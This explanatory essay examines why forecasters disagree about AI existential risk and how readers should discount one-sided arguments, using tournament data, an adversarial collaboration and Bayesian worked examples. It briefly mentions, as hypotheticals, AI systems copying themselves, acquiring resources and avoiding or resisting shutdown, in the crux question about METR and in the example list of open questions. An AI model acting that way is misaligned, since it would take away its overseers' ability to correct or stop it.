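The experts' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive spread further apart. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of the forecast dates rose by 35% among experts and fell by 38% among superforecasters. A few very distant dates can have a large effect on standard deviation, so most experts may not have moved apart.

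The tournament may not have been a good test of what happens when people hear each other's arguments. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of hastily written notes, large teams of mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for feedback. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months spent partly on other questions wasn't enough to absorb them.

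*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a LessWrong post in which one participant, Peter McCluskey, recalled having mostly forgotten, after so much time on the site, that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype. McCluskey was therefore unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped. A one-sided argument pool might leave people badly prepared to argue even for the side they know best.

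### Eight weeks of closer contact

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people. It recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

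The project was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The institute paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

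The sceptics also had a reading list, which included a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Most of the extra material therefore supported the case for danger. If the sceptics' estimates were low because they hadn't heard that case, the material should have raised their estimates.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
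|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates barely changed, and their median and mean moved in opposite directions. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments may not explain the change. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

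How much the groups converged also depends on how the gap is measured. The gap between the medians fell by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. In terms of odds, the concerned group's median was about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. If each unfamiliar argument should double or halve the odds, the groups began about 8.4 arguments apart and were still about 7.7 apart after eight weeks of debate, reading and news together.

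### What the two groups disagreed about

At the end, participants listed what they thought were the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that both groups could summarise the other's case well. They sorted each group's own arguments into six types. The sceptics' summaries covered five of the concerned group's types, and the concerned group's summaries covered four of the sceptics'. The concerned group left out the arguments that there isn't enough evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI that could cause extinction.

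These omissions could matter, because Rosenberg and colleagues think two of the main causes of the disagreement are what goals AI systems will develop and how long they will take to surpass people. The concerned group may have understood the sceptics least well on the points that most divided the two groups. But with room for only three arguments each, its members may have thought other arguments were stronger.

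The groups agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. But their median dates for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future differed widely, at 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

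The two groups also started from different assumptions about which outcome needed explaining. Many sceptics thought that several things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while some of the concerned participants thought that several things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. If catastrophe requires four failures, each with a 30% chance, its probability is 0.8%. If it can be avoided only through three successes, each with a 90% chance, its probability is 27%. Two people could therefore know the same arguments, make reasonable-looking estimates at every step and still disagree as much as these groups did.

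Participants even disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower their risk estimates. When asked how their estimates would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten said they would raise them, eight said they would lower them and four said neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was near. Telling everyone in such a group about a prediction of rapid growth would not bring their estimates closer together.

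The question expected to narrow the two groups' disagreement most was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while its absence would lower the median concerned participant's only from 25% to about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close, on average, about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

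People may be poor judges of what will change their minds. The concerned participants mostly said that particular new policies would have little effect on their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

### Explanations for the lack of convergence

A simple model separates the possible causes of the gap. Suppose a person's estimate, in log-odds, is

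starting assumption + sum of the weights of the arguments they know.

Two people can disagree because they start from different assumptions, because they weigh the same arguments differently, or because one knows arguments the other doesn't. Exchanging arguments resolves only the last kind of disagreement, and only if the listener gives the new arguments the same weight as the speaker does.

One explanation is that the argument pool was never the main cause of the gap. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a long time on the case for danger, could describe it, and still found it unconvincing. This is fairly strong evidence that those 11 people's low estimates were not due to unfamiliarity with the arguments. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers in general, since Field found that most of them knew little about instrumental convergence.

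Both sides may also have known most of the arguments before they met. The sceptics had already been through the tournament, and the concerned participants had presumably been answering objections for years. If so, the exchange contained few new arguments and was a poor test of their effect. A one-sided pool could have affected the participants years earlier, if they formed their opinions from the first arguments they heard and gave later ones less weight. The model above ignores the order in which people hear arguments, so it leaves out this possibility.

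The Harvard survey offers some support for the idea that familiar arguments have less effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the attendees who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
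| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Persuasive-arguments theory predicts this pattern, but the survey's evidence is hard to interpret. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the survey, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers. People who already knew the arguments well did not start with higher estimates than people who had hardly heard them. If the arguments had the same effect whenever someone first heard them, and the effect lasted, the well-informed attendees should have arrived more worried. But they might have learned counterarguments since, or the newcomers who chose to attend might have been unusually worried already.

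Arguments for danger seem to have much less effect on people who did not choose to hear them. In the main round of AI Impacts' polls of the American public, which had 500 participants, 20% raised their risk estimates after reading an argument, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates fell a lot in the first round, probably because each argument came with counterarguments, since estimates rose overall in the two later rounds that left them out. The control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music, was among the worst at raising estimates, but participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. The polls were small and informal, and because participants found the control so compelling, it is hard to know how much of the movement came from the arguments' content.

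Different starting assumptions, or different ideas of whom to trust, could also have kept the groups from agreeing. Tournament participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Hearing more arguments about AI would not obviously make someone more worried about nuclear war, so a general outlook probably accounts for some of the difference. But 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement discusses all three risks. A pool of one-sided arguments about catastrophes in general might produce the same correlation.

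The adversarial collaboration provides more direct evidence on trust. The concerned participants would have learned a great deal from hearing that well-known alignment researchers had halved their risk estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would not change theirs. The sceptics would have learned more from superforecasters becoming worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw such changes as a sign of new evidence rather than as opinions to copy. Even so, someone who distrusts a group's reasoning will probably give less weight to its arguments.

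*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament report, suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they faced little danger of an embarrassing result in 2100. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried others would be about the long term. The difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts need not reflect bias, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 has no reason to make extreme forecasts for 2025. Their overestimate of others' worry is what one would expect if they mostly talked to people who shared their concern, though people often overestimate how many others agree with them.

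The institute's choice of participants could also explain why so few people changed their estimates in 2023. Suppose the case for danger would persuade 30 out of 100 superforecasters to raise their estimates above 1%. If the tournament had already persuaded those 30, recruiting sceptics from the other 70 would make the arguments look ineffective. The tournament did not select superforecasters for low estimates, and few people changed their minds there either, but its participants had much less contact with each other. Neither study therefore shows how close contact would affect people whose views were not already firm.

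### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A better study would recruit people without regard to their risk estimates and ask them beforehand which arguments on a list they already knew. If the worried and sceptical participants knew almost the same arguments and still disagreed, unequal knowledge of those arguments could not explain the current gap. If they knew different arguments, learned the ones they had missed and still did not converge, one-sided argument pools were probably not the main cause. If they did converge and the pools were the cause, the participants who had the most new arguments to learn should have moved furthest.

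The same study could test whether trust in the source matters by attributing each argument at random to a superforecaster or an alignment researcher. If sceptics found an argument stronger when they thought a superforecaster had written it, the source would be affecting their judgement. Participants could also state their odds before considering any of the arguments, then say how much each one should change those odds. Their answers would be rough, but would help to separate disagreement about the arguments from disagreement about the starting odds.

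A study of such exchanges would also need a comparison group that followed the news without discussing it, because news can move both sides at once. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, a 2026 report on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their forecasts of AI's impact. Among experts who answered both the first and the eighth survey, the share who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, that answer replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common. These forecasts concerned AI's impact rather than its danger, but they show that both groups can move in the same direction within a fairly short time.

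## How far a reader should discount one-sided arguments

When a reader suspects that a forum's arguments are one-sided, taking them all at face value lets the forum's writers choose the reader's conclusion, but ignoring them means losing whatever the writers got right. One-sided arguments are a form of filtered evidence, which reaches people through a process that favors one side. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* page warns that it can be highly misleading but is still useful to people who treat it carefully. Careful treatment mostly means allowing for arguments one hasn't seen, and the size of that allowance depends on numbers that nobody knows.

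### The clever arguer

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A curious inquirer examines all the signs on the boxes and then writes down an estimate, such as an 85% chance that the diamond is in box B. A "clever arguer" works for whichever box owner pays more and chooses the conclusion before looking for reasons. The inquirer's estimate is evidence about the diamond because different signs would have changed it, while the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid.

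The reasons a one-sided arguer gives can still be evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an arguer who may state only facts but can leave some out. If boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, and box B has one, the stamp is a real reason to favour box B. But an arguer with enough signs to choose from could persuade a trusting listener to choose either box.

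Yudkowsky explains this with a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided what to report. Here are three possibilities:

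| How the speaker decided | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Chose those three flips in advance and would have reported tails too | 89% |
| Names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 6% |

The three heads multiply the odds by eight in every case. The differences come from the seven flips the speaker didn't mention. If the speaker reports every head, those seven were all tails. If the speaker names three heads whenever possible, the listener learns little, because even a coin that favours tails produces at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time.

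If instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect danger, it remains a good reason no matter who posted it or why. But selective posting changes what a reader should conclude when nobody has posted a good reply. The absence of a reply suggests that there isn't one if someone on the site would have posted any decent argument against the risk and others would have noticed it. It is very little evidence if such an argument would probably never have surfaced there.

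A convincing case for a claim is some evidence that the claim is true, even when it comes from a hired arguer. dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that making a convincing case takes work, and that for many false claims it can't be done with ordinary resources. Suppose clever people can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. A convincing case then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5. If they could make one for only 10% of false claims, it would multiply the odds by nine.

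Listeners can also learn from when an arguer runs out of points. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, Yudkowsky said that the listener's estimate should start at 50%, rise with each point the arguer makes, and drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because no more points are coming. Another commenter suggested comparing the finished case with the one the same arguer would have made from evenly balanced evidence, then raising the estimate if the actual case is better and lowering it if it is worse. If lightning kills the arguer before the first point, the estimate should stay at about 50%, because the silence has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

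Writers on a forum have been making the case for danger without a break for many years. A reader could ask how convincing a case the same people would have built by now if the evidence had been evenly balanced. This is hard to answer because there is no second forum, where equally able writers argued for a false conclusion, to compare it with.

### From 5% to 37% and back

Suppose a reader starts with a p(doom) of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. On a forum they read eight pro-risk arguments and two anti-risk ones, all independent. Each pro-risk argument multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each anti-risk argument divides them by 1.5. The two anti-risk arguments cancel two of the pro-risk ones, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and the reader ends up at about 37%.

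Now suppose the forum passes on 80% of the pro-risk arguments but only 20% of the anti-risk ones. The reader has seen eight pro-risk arguments and two anti-risk ones, so the full pool probably contains about ten on each side. These cancel, and the estimate returns to 5%. The reader still gives every argument they saw its full weight, but also allows for the two pro-risk and eight anti-risk arguments they never saw.

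Scaling up in this way is only a shortcut. If the forum showed the reader half of the arguments on each side, scaling up would add eight more pro-risk arguments and two more anti-risk ones, and the reader's estimate would rise because of arguments they had never read.

A more careful version starts with 20 open questions, such as whether AI systems will resist being switched off. If a catastrophe is coming, the answer to each question provides a pro-risk argument 60% of the time and an anti-risk one 40% of the time. If no catastrophe is coming, these figures are the other way round. That is why each argument changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The reader has seen ten answers and has to decide what the ten missing ones imply. With pass rates of 80% and 20%, the probability that an answer stays hidden is

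0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44

if a catastrophe is coming, and

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56

if it isn't. Each missing answer therefore multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79. Ten of them multiply the odds by about 0.09, which almost exactly cancels the factor of 11.4 from the arguments the reader saw. The estimate comes out at 5.1%.

The result changes a great deal if the reader guesses different pass rates for the same ten arguments:

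| Pro-risk arguments passed on | Anti-risk arguments passed on | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 30% | 11% |
| 60% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 20% | 80% | 87% |

When both sides' answers pass at the same rate, the missing ones favour neither side and the reader's estimate should stay at 37%. If the forum mostly held back pro-risk arguments, it would be alarming that eight still got through.

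The reader also has to guess how many questions there are. With pass rates of 80% and 20%, the estimate is 15% if there are 15 questions and 0.5% if there are 30. With 30 questions, the reader should end up less worried than they started, because a forum that passes on most pro-risk arguments should have shown them more than eight if the danger were real. The same reasoning applies when the clever arguer stops early.

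All of these figures assume that the arguments are independent. If the eight pro-risk arguments are versions of three, and the two anti-risk ones are separate, the estimate is 7% before any correction for filtering. Overlap among the hidden arguments also changes the estimate. If the pool has ten arguments on each side, but the ten anti-risk ones reduce to four because several depend on AGI being far away, the reader's estimate should return to 37%. If the ten pro-risk arguments reduce to four instead, it should be 0.5%.

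Nobody has measured these pass rates on a real forum, and counting posts can't reveal them unless the person counting knows what the balance of arguments ought to be. The calculation is useful for showing which guesses matter, but anyone who wants a particular estimate can easily find pass rates that produce it.

### The exchange under Sempere's essay

The commenter who told Sempere that extra effort matters less as a field gets older was apparently Rob Bensinger. Sempere mentions in the exchange that the commenter works in research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Rob Bensinger* page lists Bensinger under communications. This match doesn't prove that he wrote the comments.

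The MIRI commenter didn't deny that selection happens. The commenter observed that people probably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but can still judge whether those sentences are true. The commenter also argued that when a debate has gone on for decades with advocates on both sides, readers can find the main arguments with a few more minutes of searching, so they don't have to fall back on uncertainty.

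Searching for missing arguments can be much better than guessing pass rates. If the reader in the example looked for the eight missing anti-risk arguments and found five, they would know eight pro-risk arguments and seven anti-risk ones. Simply counting those would give an estimate of about 7%, close to the 5% implied by the full pool.

The MIRI commenter's advice works only if someone has developed the missing arguments. A member of Sempere's forecasting group thought that people who dismissed AI risk quickly would probably give weak reasons if pressed, but might make a much more competitive case if they had to spend years on it. Sceptics outside the forums have published more since 2023, so the advice is probably more useful now than when the exchange took place.

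The MIRI commenter's argument about counting was stronger. After the commenter cited their own list of reasons to be less pessimistic, another user objected that one such post counted for little against everything MIRI had published about the dangers. The commenter replied that the number of times someone argues for a claim isn't a reason to discount it. Someone who thinks the risk is very high should write mostly about why. If readers treat a one-sided list as a trick, and a balanced list as proof that the writer isn't worried, no sincere writer can persuade them. Readers have to base any discount on a model of the arguers, or of the process that produced their arguments.

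The example supports this, because eight arguments against two could come from a forum with equal pass rates or from one with rates of 80% and 20%, and the right estimate is 37% for one and 5% for the other. But Sempere's complaint rested on a claim about the process, as the MIRI commenter asked for, and not on a count. In the same exchange, Sempere said that nobody needs a conspiracy to explain why there are so many medieval proofs of God, and that the problem may lie with the group even if each member is honest. That claim still leaves the strength of the filter unknown.

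Honest writers can also disclose that they have selected their arguments. A list that appears to be the one the commenter cited gives more than a dozen reasons not to be extremely pessimistic, with a warning that they are heavily filtered evidence. The last two entries are redacted, so people sometimes withhold reassuring arguments as well as alarming ones.

The two also disagreed about which way the filter biases estimates. The MIRI commenter thought the most important filter probably favoured lower estimates, because machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on AI risk and have financial and social reasons to deny that their field is dangerous. According to the commenter, MIRI itself set out to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, then became worried, and lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel, partly because it had become too gloomy. The commenter accepted, however,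 that by 2023 the effective altruism community rewarded people for "medium-sized" risk estimates.

The commenter works for MIRI and so has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it may be compatible with Sempere's, because the commenter was describing intellectual life in general and Sempere was describing one community. A person who gets most of their arguments from LessWrong could be seeing arguments filtered in the opposite direction from those that someone hears from colleagues at an AI company.

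Sempere was still willing to update on strong evidence, such as an experiment or a mathematical proof, but much less on "weak or fuzzy arguments". The arithmetic supports this. If a single pro-risk result multiplied the odds by 100 and eight hidden anti-risk arguments of ordinary strength divided them by about 26, a reader who started at 5% would still end up at 17%. If the result had multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the hidden arguments would easily have outweighed it.

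Some readers discount other people's estimates as well as their arguments. A commenter who works at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, described finding the arguments of very worried people fairly persuasive, settling on a somewhat lower estimate than theirs, and then lowering it further, to about 5%, because of concerns like Sempere's. The same commenter saw that this could encourage worried people to exaggerate. If everyone halved the estimates they heard, someone who believed 20% would have to say 40% to be understood correctly. Readers also risk discounting twice, because people like this commenter have already allowed for the filter in their estimates.

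### Simulated groups that reason correctly

A group's opinion can shift a lot because its members are learning from each other. Suppose three doctors each think a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each then sees a different test result that triples the odds, which puts all three at 75%. When they share their results, the odds rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%. This shift is group polarization, and the new estimate is correct if the tests are independent and the doctors haven't left out any results.

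*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) presents NormAN, a set of simulation tools for studying groups like this. The modeller first decides whether a claim, such as "this patient has lung cancer", is true. The program then generates evidence to match. If the patient has lung cancer, and 20% of people with lung cancer have bronchitis, the program gives the patient a 20% chance of having bronchitis. Each simulated agent discovers some of the evidence and passes items on to others. It then estimates how likely the claim is from all the items it has, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.

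Because the claim has a true answer, the modeller can check whether discussion makes the agents more accurate. The models of Pedraza and colleagues and of Mäs and Flache have no true answer, so they can show that a group has become more extreme but not whether it was right to do so. Assaad and colleagues complain that researchers often assume bias and irrationality must cause surprising patterns of opinion, including shifts to extremes after discussion.

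Because the agents exchange evidence instead of just their conclusions, they also avoid some double counting. If two agents pass on the same X-ray result, a third can count it once. A forum reader who sees two people give a p(doom) of 40% can't tell whether they have separate reasons or read the same post. Even one-sided arguments may therefore be more useful to a reader than a list of estimates.

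None of this means that a shift on a real forum is learning. In the basic version of NormAN, every agent knows exactly how each piece of evidence bears on the claim. Real people disagree about that, as the concerned and sceptical participants did when asked whether very fast economic growth would be a good or bad sign. The agents also update on the evidence without correcting for the fact that someone chose to pass it on. If they shared only the signs that pointed towards cancer, they could interpret each one correctly and still become too confident.

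NormAN has settings for how agents choose what to share and how convinced they must be before they join the debate. A modeller could use these to simulate a forum where doubters stay quiet, then measure how far the agents' final beliefs are from those they would have held with all the evidence. This could show how large a bias has to be before it seriously distorts beliefs, but it wouldn't reveal the pass rates on LessWrong.

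### When discounting becomes an excuse

Yudkowsky expected people to misuse the idea of filtered evidence, and warned against the reply "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it." Someone annoyed by an argument has usually followed the dispute and already knows the best arguments for their own side, so they have no reason to assume there are other good ones they haven't heard. Someone new to a subject who has heard only one side has much more reason to be careful.

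Two people can therefore need different discounts for the same posts. Suppose a sceptic already took all ten anti-risk arguments in the example into account in reaching 5%. Eight pro-risk arguments that are new to this person should multiply their odds by about 26 and raise their estimate to 57%. They have no reason to discount that estimate for missing anti-risk arguments, because they have already counted them all. The newcomer in the example read the same eight pro-risk arguments but should return to 5%.

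Sempere recognised the danger too, and wondered near the end of the essay whether other people's arguments could still change the author's mind. The essay lists some things that could, including how well different views predicted AI progress, first-hand experience with the latest models, and the opinions of people trusted for independent reasons. Someone who discounts a forum's arguments but can't name anything that would raise their estimate has probably stopped weighing evidence.

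It helps to write down how many good arguments against the risk the forum has neglected before looking for them. If a reader expects eight and finds only two after a serious search, the filter was probably weaker than they thought, and their estimate of the risk should rise. Yudkowsky similarly writes that nobody can really trust natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. One commenter objected that bad opponents don't prove a theory right, and that its predictions are a better test. Weak sceptical arguments could mean that the case for danger is sound, or that few capable people have worked on the other side.

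The same correction should apply wherever a person gets their arguments. Suppose a machine-learning researcher starts at 5% and hears eight anti-risk arguments and two pro-risk ones from colleagues. Taken at face value, these would lower the estimate to 0.5%. If the colleagues pass on 80% of anti-risk arguments and 20% of pro-risk ones, the estimate should go back up to about 5%. A researcher who would make this adjustment for LessWrong but not for work is using it as an excuse to dismiss the forum's arguments.
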